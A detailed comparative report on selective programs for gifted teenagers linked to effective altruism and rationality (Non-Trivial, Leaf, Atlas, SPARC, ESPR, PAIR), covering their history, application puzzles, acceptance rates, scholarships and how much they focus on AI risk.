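# Non-Trivial compared with the Atlas Fellowship, ESPR, Leaf and similar programs for talented teenagers

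## The programs and how they are connected

Non-Trivial is a free online research program for people aged 14 to 20. Peter McIntyre, who had spent five years at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, started it in 2022. It belongs to a small group of programs that look for very able teenagers and try to interest them in large, neglected problems. The others are SPARC, an American summer camp that started in 2012; the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), which followed SPARC's model; Leaf, which began in Britain and now teaches online; and the Atlas Fellowship, which ran in 2022 and 2023 and then closed.

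All of the programs grew out of two overlapping movements. People in effective altruism (EA) use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The rationality community is a looser network, centred on the forum LessWrong, whose members study and practise better reasoning and decision-making. Many people in both worry about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale or irreversible harm. Work to prevent such harm is called AI safety.

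### Why teenagers

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, writes for university students and older readers, who have already made some choices that limit their options. Non-Trivial's stated aim, in *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, is to reach students before "option-constraining decisions", such as choosing a degree.

Jamie Harris, who took over Leaf in 2022, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*. Teenagers are already choosing subjects, internships and projects. Schools reward them for getting into university and showing how clever they are, but offer little help in deciding what to do with their abilities. Harris argues that, left to themselves, they default to careers that bring family approval or status, or to problems the media have made vivid, while less familiar problems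 lack able people. The founders of Atlas were blunter in their April 2022 launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, complaining that much of the world's talent spends its free time "rowing to get into Harvard".

The argument depends on a short program being able to influence a decision as important as the choice of a degree. Harris has a little evidence that it can. Leaf's online programs on choosing a degree, run in early 2023, did affect what participants chose, though fewer teenagers found the subject appealing than Harris had expected. A drawback of starting so early is that funders must wait a long time to learn whether they backed the right people, because, as Non-Trivial acknowledges in its own review, a sixteen-year-old usually needs several years before doing any work on the problems in question.

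### SPARC, ESPR and FABRIC

SPARC, the Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition, came first. Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders*, credits five founders: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. In a notice for a *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, however, Critch named Christiano and Steinhardt as the organisers, together with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, and listed Zhang and himself among the instructors.

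According to an alumnus in *SPARC applications are now live*, people around CFAR set up the camp to get mathematics students interested in effective altruism and in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The focus has since widened. The alumnus attended in a later year and may not know the founders' motives first-hand, but the camp's main early backer had similar hopes. This was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was long the main funder of these programs and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When it renewed its support for SPARC through a grant to CFAR, it was especially interested in the chance that students would come away more aware of effective altruism.

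SPARC is now an independent charity. Zhang, a mathematics professor at San Jose State University, directs it, and about 30 students attend its free ten-day camp. In a funding request for the 2026 camp, SPARC reported that it had run every year since 2012 and did not expect to stop within the next few years.

The European branch began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, which was inspired by SPARC and formally affiliated with it. FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that now runs the branch, recounts its history in PAIR's *FAQs* but doesn't name EuroSPARC's founders. The camp became ESPR and moved to the UK for 2017 and 2018. Jan Kulveit took over as director in 2019, and a new legal entity in Prague took over operations. From 2022 the team had the money to run several camps a year, and in 2023 it adopted the name FABRIC for the whole enterprise.

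In ESPR's *FAQ*, FABRIC presents the camp as ten days on how to work things out and make good decisions, with AI as one topic beside game theory, cryptography and communication. Davey's 2018 description of ESPR as "explicitly focused on AI risk" does not fit the present camp. Students who want more AI can choose a separate camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), which FABRIC first ran in the summer of 2023 as an experimental variant of ESPR. Both take place at a country house in Somerset, with around 30 students each. The camps share an application form, but a student may attend only one in a given year.

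FABRIC has also run the Asian Spring Programme on Rationality, which met in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in 2024 and 2025. Its joint venture with SPARC, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), alternates between Europe and the United States and met in Oxford in March 2024. FABRIC listed four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and only two, ESPR and PAIR, for 2026.

### Atlas

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx launched the Atlas Fellowship in April 2022. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) describes a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer program for about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from anywhere in the world. This was far more lavish than what any other program in the group offered. That summer Atlas ran five programs, in Berkeley and near Oxford, for 111 Fellows from 18 countries.

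For its second year, Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000, kept the free 11-day program and lowered the minimum age to 13. In the 2023 call for applications, again titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, its staff said that rationality and effective altruism had inspired them and called the Atlas community "an experiment in going beyond these communities". In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), Vollmer announced that Atlas would run no more programs, citing a changed funding landscape, results below his early hopes and the staff's wish to work on AI safety directly.

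### Leaf

Leaf began in October 2021, when a team led by Alex Holness-Tofts ran a residential pilot in the UK, "Building a Better Future", for 16 teenagers. All 16 turned up. Harris, a former teacher who took over the project in 2022 and repeated the residential that summer, would have expected about half to drop out, as often happens with free events.

In 2023 Harris ran a bigger version, the Changemakers Fellowship, with a week in an Oxford college and a mentor for each participant afterwards. It attracted many more applicants, but Harris judged that it did less for each participant. After a disappointing follow-up survey, Harris stopped running residential programs and built Leaf around online courses. Some of these start from a school subject (mathematics, history, later biology) and one starts from AI.

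*What Leaf learned about cost-effective talent development* reports that Leaf became a US charity in 2025, with Jonah Boucher as managing director. Leaf opened its courses to students worldwide in the winter of 2026 and accepted people from more than 30 countries, according to *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*. Because of this expansion, some students could not make the weekly calls from their time zones, and the share of accepted students who enrolled fell from 92% to 84%. Leaf (2026) advertised four courses for summer 2026, for ages 15 to 19.

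### Non-Trivial

Non-Trivial began as a website. McIntyre, who had set up the advising service, the headhunting and the job board at 80,000 Hours, announced it in July 2022 as a free platform for learning how to do good. Each lesson took five to ten minutes and included quizzes. One lesson was titled "Most attempts to help don't work". Anybody could sign up, and there was no community.

Within half a year, in December 2022, McIntyre opened a selective fellowship that was nearly the opposite of what the project had been. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* describes an eight-week online programme with a $500 scholarship, in which each participant starts a research, policy or entrepreneurial project. The fellowship soon replaced the lessons on the website. The organisation was explicit about its purpose at that stage. McIntyre's *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, from October 2023, states that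 the organisation considered existential risks such as advanced AI to be the world's most pressing problems.

The same notice set a target of 700 places for Fellows a year by the end of 2024. Only 132 Fellows graduated in 2024, and Non-Trivial grew instead through a new introductory tier, the Finalist Program, which 420 people completed that year. Non-Trivial renamed it the Research Foundations Program for 2025. The program lasts four weeks, and Non-Trivial chooses its Fellows from the participants, so newcomers cannot apply directly to the Fellowship.

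McIntyre began looking for a successor in July 2025 with the announcement *Non-Trivial is hiring a new CEO*. The job went to Boucher, Leaf's managing director and a former high-school teacher.

### Where each program stands

| Program | Years active | Ages | Format | Length | Cost to the family | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 2012– | High-school students | Residential, California | 10 days | Free | Active; 2026 dates were 22 July–1 August |
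| ESPR | 2016– (first as EuroSPARC) | 16–19 | Residential, Somerset | 10 days | Free; travel scholarships | Active; 2026 dates were 26 July–5 August |
| PAIR | 2023– | 16–21 | Residential, Somerset | 10 days | Free; travel scholarships | Active; 2026 dates were 22 August–1 September |
| Atlas Fellowship | 2022–2023 | 13–19 | Residential, mainly Berkeley | 11 days | Free, with a scholarship | Closed since November 2023 |
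| Leaf | 2021– | 15–19 | Online (residential programs until 2023) | 5 weeks | Sliding scale; free on request | Active; autumn dates were 12 October–22 November |
| Non-Trivial: Research Foundations Program | 2024– | 14–20 | Online | 4 weeks | Free | Active; applications for the winter round from October |
| Non-Trivial: Fellowship | 2022– | 14–20 | Online | 8 weeks | Free, with scholarships | Active; last round June–August |

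Age limits some applicants' choices. ESPR and PAIR cannot take anyone under 16 when camp starts, because of the venue's rules, and Leaf's minimum age is 15. A 14-year-old can apply only to Non-Trivial and possibly SPARC, which advertises for high-schoolers without giving an age.

Neither SPARC nor FABRIC lists dates for 2027 on its homepage, and the latest camps shown are those of summer 2026. FABRIC took applications for its 2026 camps until 12 January, so a student who hopes to attend in 2027 may want to look for the form over the winter. Non-Trivial held its 2026 Research Foundations Program in February and March. Leaf and Non-Trivial together plan to teach 1,600 students in their main programs in the year ahead.

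### What Leaf and Non-Trivial share

Leaf and Non-Trivial grew closer over about three years. Harris noticed early on that some of the most promising people in the Changemakers Fellowship had already been through Non-Trivial's fellowship or Leaf's own online programs. In 2025 Leaf listed Non-Trivial among its "referral partners", outside organisations to which it could send its graduates. By early 2026 the two were pooling resources, and Boucher was setting strategy for both.

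Later in 2026 Non-Trivial moved under the legal umbrella of Leaf Inc., a US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status. The host in such an arrangement provides the legal identity through which a project can receive donations and sign contracts. Non-Trivial had a similar arrangement in 2023 with Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA projects. Non-Trivial and Leaf call the 2026 move an operational consolidation rather than a merger, and say that their programs remain distinct.

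Boucher leads the joint operation full time, with Harris, McIntyre and Joy Weirsum as advisers. The founder of Non-Trivial and the person who built up Leaf's online courses therefore no longer manage the programs day to day. The two programs share an alumni database, which Boucher offers to search for university groups looking for incoming students. Carina Initiatives, a foundation devoted to mathematical talent, is the anchor funder of the joint operation.

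For students, Leaf and Non-Trivial are still separate programs, each with its own application form, calendar and day-to-day leaders. Leaf teaches set courses and asks families who can afford it to pay, whereas Non-Trivial is free and builds its Fellowship around the student's own project. Leaf recommends Non-Trivial to its students as a next step and refers some of its graduates there, but students admitted to one program are not automatically admitted to the other.

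Leaf and Non-Trivial share a chief executive, a legal entity and an anchor funder, so trouble with any of these would affect both programs. Donors who support both to spread their risk therefore spread it less than they would by supporting two independent programs.

There is no public record of a formal tie between FABRIC and either Leaf or Non-Trivial. In its FAQ for ESPR, FABRIC explains in some detail how the camp relates to SPARC, PAIR and WARP but does not mention Leaf or Non-Trivial. Carina Initiatives funds all three organizations, but that does not make them partners. Atlas had no documented tie to any of the others either. When a reader of the 2022 launch announcement asked about alternatives, Atlas pointed to ESPR and SPARC as "somewhat similar programs" but claimed no connection with them. Vollmer named no successor in the closing letter and referred disappointed applicants to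 a list of community opportunities, a reading list and some online resources.

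## How applicants are found and selected

### Reaching students

Non-Trivial recruits through competitions that already attract able teenagers. It sponsored the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, and *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* lists other partnerships with a science fair, a debating championship and the American Mathematics Competitions. Its newsletter had more than 110,000 subscribers by October 2023, according to *Two positions at Non-Trivial*. Universities also pass on its advertisements. For example, the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez published a notice, *$500 Scholarship Opportunity* (2024), which mentions the money first and then describes projects by olympiad contestants.

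Leaf recruits through schools. Parkstone, a school in Poole, England, has a 2026 flyer on its website in which Leaf offers courses and help with university and job searches. Harris once tried paid advertisements for Leaf's history course, mostly on Instagram, but they did poorly, partly because of technical trouble with the account. Non-Trivial and Atlas had much more success with paid advertisements, and Harris suspected this was because those programs offered participants money.

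In 2022 Atlas also paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it then accepted. One reader of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* worried that this would encourage glowing references for mediocre students, but the organisers replied that nominations played no part in admission.

Harris has some evidence on how teenagers come across effective altruism, but not on how they find the programs. In 2023 Harris asked British teenagers who had been offered places by Leaf how they had heard of effective altruism. Of the 63 who already knew the term, 14 had met it first or mainly through Leaf, nine at school, seven through Non-Trivial and only one through 80,000 Hours. All 63 had applied to Leaf, which inflates Leaf's share, and the sample is so small that Non-Trivial's 11% is compatible with a true share of about 5% to 21%. Harris had not mentioned effective altruism on the pages advertising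 the two programs, but had explained the connection on Leaf's "About" page and in its FAQ.

Most of Leaf's students are new, or nearly new, to effective altruism and related ideas. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* reports that half of the accepted students had had no contact with effective altruism, 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten in the previous three months. Only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such sources.

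Leaf's application doubles as outreach. Anyone who applies can study a course on their own, and 1,127 people finished one this way in the first two rounds of 2026. The winter application also generated about 7,000 newsletter subscriptions for six partner organisations, including 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety, so even rejected applicants may keep hearing from such groups.

### What each program looks for

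In their 2023 call for applications, Atlas's staff said they selected for rationality, intelligence and agency, not for "value alignment", meaning agreement with their own values. By agency they meant a habit of finding and pursuing one's own solutions without prompting. According to the Atlas Fellowship website, signs of ability included an SAT score of at least 1500 out of 1600, an olympiad medal or original research, but students from less usual backgrounds could show their ability just as well by solving the problems in the application.

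Leaf selects for talent, agency, altruism and honesty, whereas Atlas claimed not to consider applicants' values. Altruism and honesty are hard to judge from an application form because applicants can usually guess which answers selectors want.

FABRIC advertised its 2026 camps for "mathematically talented students". According to its FAQ, ESPR also encourages applications from students with a passion for philosophy, economics or history.

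Non-Trivial has never required a background in effective altruism. When McIntyre launched the Fellowship, it mattered more that applicants could become interested in a project that might improve the world. Non-Trivial's most advanced tier likewise requires no existing experience, according to Borderless' listing, *Research Scholars Program*. Yet *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students*, which advertises Leaf and Non-Trivial together, recommends Non-Trivial to students with "a track record of academic/competition excellence" and Leaf to open-minded students who enjoy discussion. Students without prizes may apply to Non-Trivial, but they will probably compete with many who have them.

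### The applications

Atlas had the longest process, with a preliminary form of up to an hour, two to five hours of written answers, and interviews. The staff asked for "fresh and weird arguments" instead of polished essays. One question was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music.

The first question on the website was a logic puzzle. Aisha analyses Brett's genes, Brett analyses Carmen's, and Carmen analyses Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius lack it, and Carmen's genes are unknown. Is anyone with the gene analysing someone without it?

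It is tempting to answer that there is too little information. But Carmen either has the gene or lacks it:

- If Carmen has it, Carmen is analysing Darius, who lacks it.
- If Carmen lacks it, Brett, who has it, is analysing Carmen.

The answer is yes in both cases, even though nobody can tell which pair makes it true. The puzzle requires no genetics and hardly any mathematics, but it tests whether applicants work through the possibilities or stop at the missing fact. It is a variant of a well-known puzzle about married and unmarried people looking at one another, so some applicants will have answered from memory.

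Non-Trivial's application takes under an hour. Borderless' *Research Foundations Program* describes about 25 minutes of brainteasers from philosophy and mathematics, followed by 20 minutes of puzzles. In *Non-Trivial Questions*, Manolidis (2025), a rejected applicant, describes three of the brainteasers. In one, applicants had to write up to 140 characters that a human reviewer would recognise as human but an AI reviewer would classify as AI-generated. In another, they had to say how many digital copies of human brains, if any, would justify sacrificing a human worker to save them. This question has no agreed answer, so the marker has to judge the reasoning.

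The third was a game for five players in which each player submits a number. If *x* is your number and *Y* is the sum of the other four, your score is *x*(50 − *Y* − *x*).

If all five players choose the same number *x*, each scores *x*(50 − 5*x*), which is highest at *x* = 5, where each gets 125 points. But if the other four choose 5, you do best by choosing 15, which gives you 225 points and each of them only 75. Every player has the same incentive. The only shared choice at which no player can gain by changing their own number is 25/3, or about 8.3. Each player then gets about 69 points, little more than half of the 125 they could get by cooperating.

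Manolidis first chose 5 to show altruism, then switched to 25 to show off more mathematics. (25 is the best choice only if the other four numbers add up to zero.) Both choices were partly guesses about what Non-Trivial wanted to see, so the answer is weaker evidence of either altruism or skill.

Leaf's process is short as well. According to *Leaf Summer 2026*, applicants fill in a form that takes about 30 minutes and then take a puzzle and personality assessment. They must speak fluent English.

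FABRIC's *Application process 2026* sets out three steps for ESPR and PAIR:

1. Applicants complete a form with one task and a few open questions, on which FABRIC advises spending no more than two hours.
2. FABRIC invites some of them to do further tasks, again for about two hours in total.
3. Those who do well have an online interview about themselves, their interests and the camp.

FABRIC planned to announce its first decisions for 2026 by 26 January and its final ones by 9 March. Applicants may use a language model if they disclose which one and how they used it, although FABRIC doubts that it will give them interesting answers. The interview offers some protection against answers that applicants didn't write themselves, because they have to talk without a prepared text.

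### Acceptance rates

| Program and period | Applications | Students chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 2022 | Over 7,000 | 111 or 128 | Under 2% |
| Non-Trivial Fellowship, December 2022 to October 2023 | Over 25,000 | 161 graduates | Under 1% |
| Non-Trivial Fellowship, 2024 | Over 10,000 | About 150 | Under 1.5% |
| Non-Trivial Research Foundations Program, 2026 | 3,823 | 532 | 13.9% |
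| Non-Trivial Fellowship, 2026 | The same 3,823 | 137 | 3.6% |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | 3,901 | About 440 | 11.2% |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | 3,580 | About 480 | 13.5% |

The tutoring company Lumiere Education states that Atlas selected 128 Fellows from over 7,000 applicants, while Atlas counted 111 participants in its summer programs. Most likely, Atlas chose 128 students and 111 of them attended, but this is unconfirmed. The acceptance rate is below 2% with either figure. FABRIC does not tell applicants how many people apply to ESPR.

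These rates are a poor guide to how strong the students are. Suppose a program has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, an acceptance rate of 10%. If it then advertises a large prize and attracts 9,000 more applicants, none of them good enough to get in, the rate falls to 1% but the same 100 students attend. A short application form has a similar effect, because applying takes little time.

Non-Trivial once received over 25,000 applications in less than a year, and it received 3,823 for the 2026 program. Yet the students it accepted in 2026 had the highest median puzzle score of any cohort so far. Someone judging by the acceptance rate alone would have concluded that the program was getting worse. The comparison is rough, because Non-Trivial had meanwhile added the introductory tier and changed its awards.

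### What the test scores show

The median student accepted to Non-Trivial's 2026 introductory program scored just below the 99.9th percentile of adults on the puzzle test, while Leaf's accepted students average the 91st percentile.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Non-Trivial reports a median and Leaf an average. No percentile can exceed 100, so a few low scores can lower the average a lot while hardly changing the median. For example, nine students at the 99th percentile and one at the 19th have an average of 91 and a median of 99.

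Both figures probably overstate the students' ability somewhat. Test results depend partly on luck, so a program that picks people for their high scores also picks people who were lucky. Their average would probably be lower on a second, equivalent test. Scores near the very top are also hard to measure precisely, because only about one person in a comparison group of 1,000 adults would score above the 99.9th percentile.

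Cheating is also a problem with any online test. In 2026 Non-Trivial for the first time excluded applicants whose dishonesty it had verified. If this affected the scores, it should have lowered them, but they rose. However, Non-Trivial could exclude only the people it caught, and a language model can now solve many such puzzles.

Even an honest, accurate score measures only part of what the programs want. OPM's *Cognitive Ability Tests*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, says such tests assess abilities that include reasoning, memory, and verbal and mathematical ability. Clearer Thinking's *Beyond Simple Intelligence Tests* says that traditional intelligence tests measure IQ, but that nobody really knows what IQ is. A high score is decent evidence that a student can handle difficult material, but little evidence of agency and none of altruism.

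Non-Trivial also reports that its 2024 Fellows averaged 1558 on the SAT, compared with 1550 for Harvard students and 1533 for participants in that year's introductory program. The eight-point difference between Fellows and Harvard students is negligible, and only 61 Fellows supplied a score. The scores suggest only that many Fellows would fit in academically at a very selective university.

### Whom the applications miss

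When Non-Trivial opened its first Fellowship to students in the EU and the UK, a commenter on McIntyre's announcement tried the puzzle test and objected that its synonym questions, and to a lesser extent its analogies, were much easier for native English speakers. A program in English has to check that its students can follow it, but a vocabulary test also ranks a fluent speaker with a large vocabulary above an equally good reasoner who learned English at school. The commenter also disliked that applicants saw their scores at the end, because this would encourage them to game the test and might leave some feeling inadequate.

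An Atlas Finalist, a runner-up, made a similar complaint about the written questions. Atlas asked for unpolished answers, but the Finalist believed that applicants still had to frame their thoughts the way Atlas's staff thought, a skill that elite schools teach better. Four of the 2022 Fellows came from a single English school, according to *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*. Friends telling one another about the program may explain this as much as any bias in the marking, but it is an odd result for a worldwide search for about 100 people.

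In its 2024 review, Non-Trivial regretted not trying harder to attract top scorers on its puzzles, given how many promising applicants it had turned away. It aimed to raise the number of top scorers from 53 to 100 in 2025. About 46% of the Fellows it admitted in 2024 described themselves as female, non-binary or other, and about 14% as Black, Hispanic, Native American or another ethnicity that was neither white nor Asian.

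The best evidence that Non-Trivial has wrongly rejected applicants comes from Leaf, which referred 43 of its winter graduates to Non-Trivial's introductory program in 2026. Twenty had not applied there on their own. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23 on the basis of an application that takes under an hour, then accepted them after they did well in Leaf's five weeks of coursework.

These 23 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate because they come from a small group who applied to both programs, got into Leaf and did well there. Nobody knows how many of the other rejected applicants would have done the same. A later acceptance also doesn't prove that the student did well at Non-Trivial. However, a good performance at Leaf can reverse a rejection from Non-Trivial.

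Non-Trivial uses the same principle to choose Fellows. In 2026, it accepted 532 students to the introductory program, of whom 417 finished, and it admitted 137 people to the Fellowship. It could judge each candidate on four weeks of work, which is much harder to fake than a puzzle score.

### The dispute over scholarships

Non-Trivial's scholarships started at $500, far below Atlas's $50,000 (later $10,000), with separate prizes of up to $30,000 in total for the best projects. The scholarship was still $500 in *Summer program for high schoolers*, Non-Trivial's call for summer 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers*, a record of an October 2024 grant, mentions $2,000 scholarships, and EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* gives the same amount for July 2025.

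For 2026, Non-Trivial advertised competitive awards rather than a payment to every Fellow. Fellows could apply for $1,000 project grants. Those it selected as Research Scholars, its top tier, would receive at least $2,000, and three of them would receive $10,000. It ultimately awarded $21,000 in project grants, $42,000 in scholarships and $7,000 in special prizes.

Atlas's $50,000 scholarship caused a public argument after Open Philanthropy made Atlas a further grant in December 2022. The critic who started it had attended SPARC and applied to Atlas unsuccessfully. The critic argued that SPARC and ESPR had attracted excellent students for years with only a free camp. A $25,000 scholarship might have drawn 80–90% of the same applicants, the critic said, and $5,000 with no conditions perhaps just as many good ones. The critic also said that many Fellows had parents who could pay for university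 anyway, and that Atlas seemed to find its students through olympiads, where other programs already looked. When asked for data, the critic more or less conceded that the percentages were guesses.

Several Fellows answered that the money was meant to give them freedom. Most scholarships pay only for tuition, but a Fellow could spend the $50,000 on education in a broad sense, such as hiring a tutor, going to a conference or taking a year off to do research. One Fellow cited Vollmer's poll of 50 to 60 Fellows. Seven had parents who were paying for everything, nine already had full scholarships, and 36 said that a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. The critic objected that Fellows had a reason to say yes if they thought the poll might lead to more money. The objection is fair, but the poll is still evidence against the idea that nearly all Fellows were rich. Another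 Fellow had the impression that most had barely touched their scholarships in the first year. Since the money did not expire, this is only weak evidence that they didn't need it.

Other defenders argued that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of the good a group does. If so, one exceptional Fellow could do more good than ten very good ones, and an extra $45,000 to attract that person would be well spent. On this view, rich applicants strengthen the case for a large sum, since a small one would not tempt them. The application also asked students to analyse an essay on AI risk. One Fellow, who later taught for Atlas, thought the prize benefited even rejected applicants, because it gave thousands of able students a reason to think hard about the essay's argument.

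The argument from heavy tails holds only if Atlas could recognise the exceptional sixteen-year-olds among its applicants and the larger scholarship attracted some who would not otherwise have applied. Nobody in the dispute had evidence that the scholarship attracted such applicants. Non-Trivial's later experience suggests that large payments aren't needed to do so, at least judging by puzzle scores, since its highest-scoring cohort came in a year when it promised no one a payment. The critic was therefore probably right that $50,000 was far more than a program needs to attract very able applicants. The Fellows' own accounts are the only evidence on whether the money let them do things they could not otherwise have done.

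## What participants do, and how much of it concerns AI risk

### Non-Trivial's worksheets and projects

Non-Trivial's students begin by deciding which problem to work on. In the four-week Research Foundations Program they fill in weekly worksheets on their values, compare global problems and draw up a career plan. Borderless also lists research toolkits, introductory calls and discussions on the chat platform Discord. The program has little classroom teaching, and Leaf and Non-Trivial's *Do you know exceptional high school students?* describes it as "independent work and peer learning".

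Fellows then spend eight weeks on a project, alone or in a team, with a facilitator as mentor. According to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, they find a project, study the problem in depth, refine their idea, build a proof of concept, improve it and present the result at a Demo Day. In 2026, 125 of the 137 Fellows finished and presented over three days in August. Non-Trivial recruited outside volunteers with relevant expertise to help score the projects.

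In 2023, one team wrote a policy proposal on information security at leading AI companies. It listed promising practices for protecting advanced models from theft and other breaches, and won the team $17,000. In a comment on *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, a team member said they had been interested in cybersecurity and finance before the Fellowship and now planned to work on AI safety or something else with a large impact. Another student developed a psychological questionnaire to measure "scout mindset", the wish to see things as they are rather than as one would like them to be.

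Non-Trivial reported in *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* that 18% of projects had scored above 8 out of 10, and it wanted to raise this to 30% in 2025. It had already rewritten three worksheets to help students choose better projects, and Fellows' average rating of the worksheets' usefulness then rose from 6.8 to 7.8. They gave slightly higher ratings, 8.1 each, to the Discord community and to question-and-answer sessions with speakers such as the philosopher Peter Singer and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

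### Leaf's courses

Leaf gives students much more structure. They take one of four courses and spend about five hours a week on it for five weeks. They do the reading, submit a problem sheet or other activity each week, and join a discussion call. In 2024, calls had about five students per facilitator. Students also do projects and can question outside experts.

The Mathematics of Morality is about how quantitative reasoning can help people act ethically. History to Shape History draws on economics and law as well as history, and Biology for a Better Tomorrow applies the life sciences to the wellbeing of people and the planet. The fourth course is called Dilemmas and Dangers in AI.

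In winter 2026, 87% of enrolled students earned a certificate, which took at least 25 hours of work. In the summer, 76% did. Some students go on to independent work. In early 2024, 32% of students on the history course proposed their own project to do afterwards.

### The camps

ESPR's classes range from mathematical logic to cognitive science. FABRIC says a list of topics does not quite capture the camp, and attributes much of the camp's value to the company of other curious students and adults. One theme it mentions is "Why do you believe what you believe, and when did it start?"

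An organiser of the 2017 camp, who had attended as a student the year before, published an unofficial post-mortem that gives a better idea of what the days were like. There were classes on machine learning, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing. Students gave two-minute talks on anything they liked, taught some of the afternoon classes, and went out into London to persuade companies to do nice things for them, which got them some free lunches. The organiser thought these activities were among the best and wished there had been more. But many students said they had no idea how to explain the camp to their families, and the organiser worried that the wide range of topics had left them without a way to organise what they had learned.

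Like ESPR, the Atlas Fellowship's 11-day program mixed classes with late-night arguments. In 2023 the core classes covered rationality, markets, agency, mathematical modelling and integrity. Students learned to make Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few simple assumptions. One Fellow from 2022 recalled looking for arbitrage in prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

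Atlas then offered optional eight-week projects, which Fellows set up and ran themselves with help from the staff. Examples on the Atlas Fellowship website include reading essays on meaning and belonging, modelling infectious diseases with a professor and studying deep learning with a tutor. Fellows could also apply to a fund for grants or investments in their own ventures. Non-Trivial's projects are also eight weeks long, but they are the main program rather than a follow-up to it.

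### How much concerns AI risk

Atlas made AI risk prominent, starting with the essay in its 2022 application. For 2023, it advertised "a special focus on artificial intelligence" on its website. However, that year's call for applications listed five core subjects, none of which was AI. Machine learning and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) were electives, alongside game theory, ending poverty, climate change and mathematical puzzles. Fellows could probably have skipped the AI electives, but they would probably have found it hard to avoid conversations about AI.

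FABRIC does most of its teaching on AI at PAIR. For the camp's first summer, ESPR's *Apply now to rationality camps* (2023) promised an in-depth understanding of how current AI systems work, mathematical theories of the human mind, and how the two relate. The camp aimed to help participants think about AI independently and come up with research ideas. FABRIC's description for 2026 is similar, and both present PAIR as a camp about how AI and minds work, not specifically about the dangers of AI.

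Leaf students who choose a course other than AI need not study AI in any depth, and most early applicants chose another course. In early 2024, Leaf offered courses in mathematics, AI and history. Leaf reported that May that the mathematics course had drawn five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. Given 1,563 applications in total, these ratios imply roughly 1,200 for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history.

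Harris concluded that courses built on school subjects attract more students than courses built on a cause. But history is also a school subject, and its low figure suggests that the appeal of mathematics mattered at least as much. Of the students who took the AI course, 68% signed up for a follow-up program, compared with 32% of the mathematics and history students. Interest in AI may well have grown since 2024, so the ratios are a poor guide to what teenagers would choose now.

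Non-Trivial is the hardest to place because it lets students choose which problem to work on but has its own views about that choice. None of the seven lessons on its original website had AI in the title. They were about doing good in general, and the first course introduced ideas such as expected value, the average of a choice's possible results weighted by their probabilities. However, its October 2023 hiring notice put existential risks such as advanced AI first, and it had awarded the security team a special prize for AI governance that year.

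There is no published figure for the share of Non-Trivial's projects that concern AI, and the available samples differ. EA Forum's page on Non-Trivial lists six student projects from 2023 and 2024, of which three are clearly about AI. The others concern scout mindset, the location of refuges after a nuclear war and the use of quantum computing against existential risk. But students who publish on a forum for effective altruists are more likely than others to have chosen a cause the movement favours. The 2024 review gives seven sample projects, including a forecast for dengue and a way to detect plant diseases, and none is about AI risk. Non-Trivial picked one for each of seven problem areas, apparently to show variety, so this sample isn't representative either.

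The most recent evidence is indirect. Non-Trivial's *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* announced eight topic-specific awards, each with its own sponsor, for the Demo Days of August 2026. Four of the sponsors work mainly on AI: the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and BlueDot and MATS, which train people to work on AI safety. Two work on animal welfare, one works on biosecurity, and the last is 80,000 Hours. No sponsor specialises in global poverty or climate change.

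The sponsors' interests affect what students might win, but they aren't evidence of what students chose to work on. The effect should be small, because the special awards were worth only a sixth as much in total as the main scholarships. Still, a Fellow working on AI could aim for more of these awards than one working on malaria. Non-Trivial put tentative lineups for the Demo Days online, and counting the titles would be a start towards a better estimate of the share of AI projects.

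### The charge of recruitment

The sharpest criticism of these programs appeared under the post-mortem of the 2017 ESPR camp. The organiser had written frankly of wanting the camp to produce people who would work on problems in rationality and effective altruism. This reminded one commenter, a former Christian, of helping to run children's holidays for a religious organisation. The holidays offered computer programming and other activities along with some religious content, but many of the staff saw making converts as the point.

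The commenter objected to advertising a program in clear thinking while running it for another purpose, because students would be coming under false pretences. The commenter did not object to effective altruism itself, or to staff hoping that students would become more altruistic. But the commenter did not think the current staff's restraint was enough, because a camp that could turn into a recruitment drive for effective altruism could, with different staff, turn into one for the Catholic Church. The commenter also expected such a camp to defeat its own purpose, because word would get around, good students and independent-minded staff would stay away, and only people who already agreed would come.

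The organiser accepted most of this but said that the goals were personal and that other staff had resisted pushing an agenda. Two guest speakers talked about effective altruism and existential risk, but the organiser said the camp was otherwise largely what it had advertised. The organiser also estimated that only about six students had learned a lot about rationality and effective altruism, and most of them had known the ideas beforehand.

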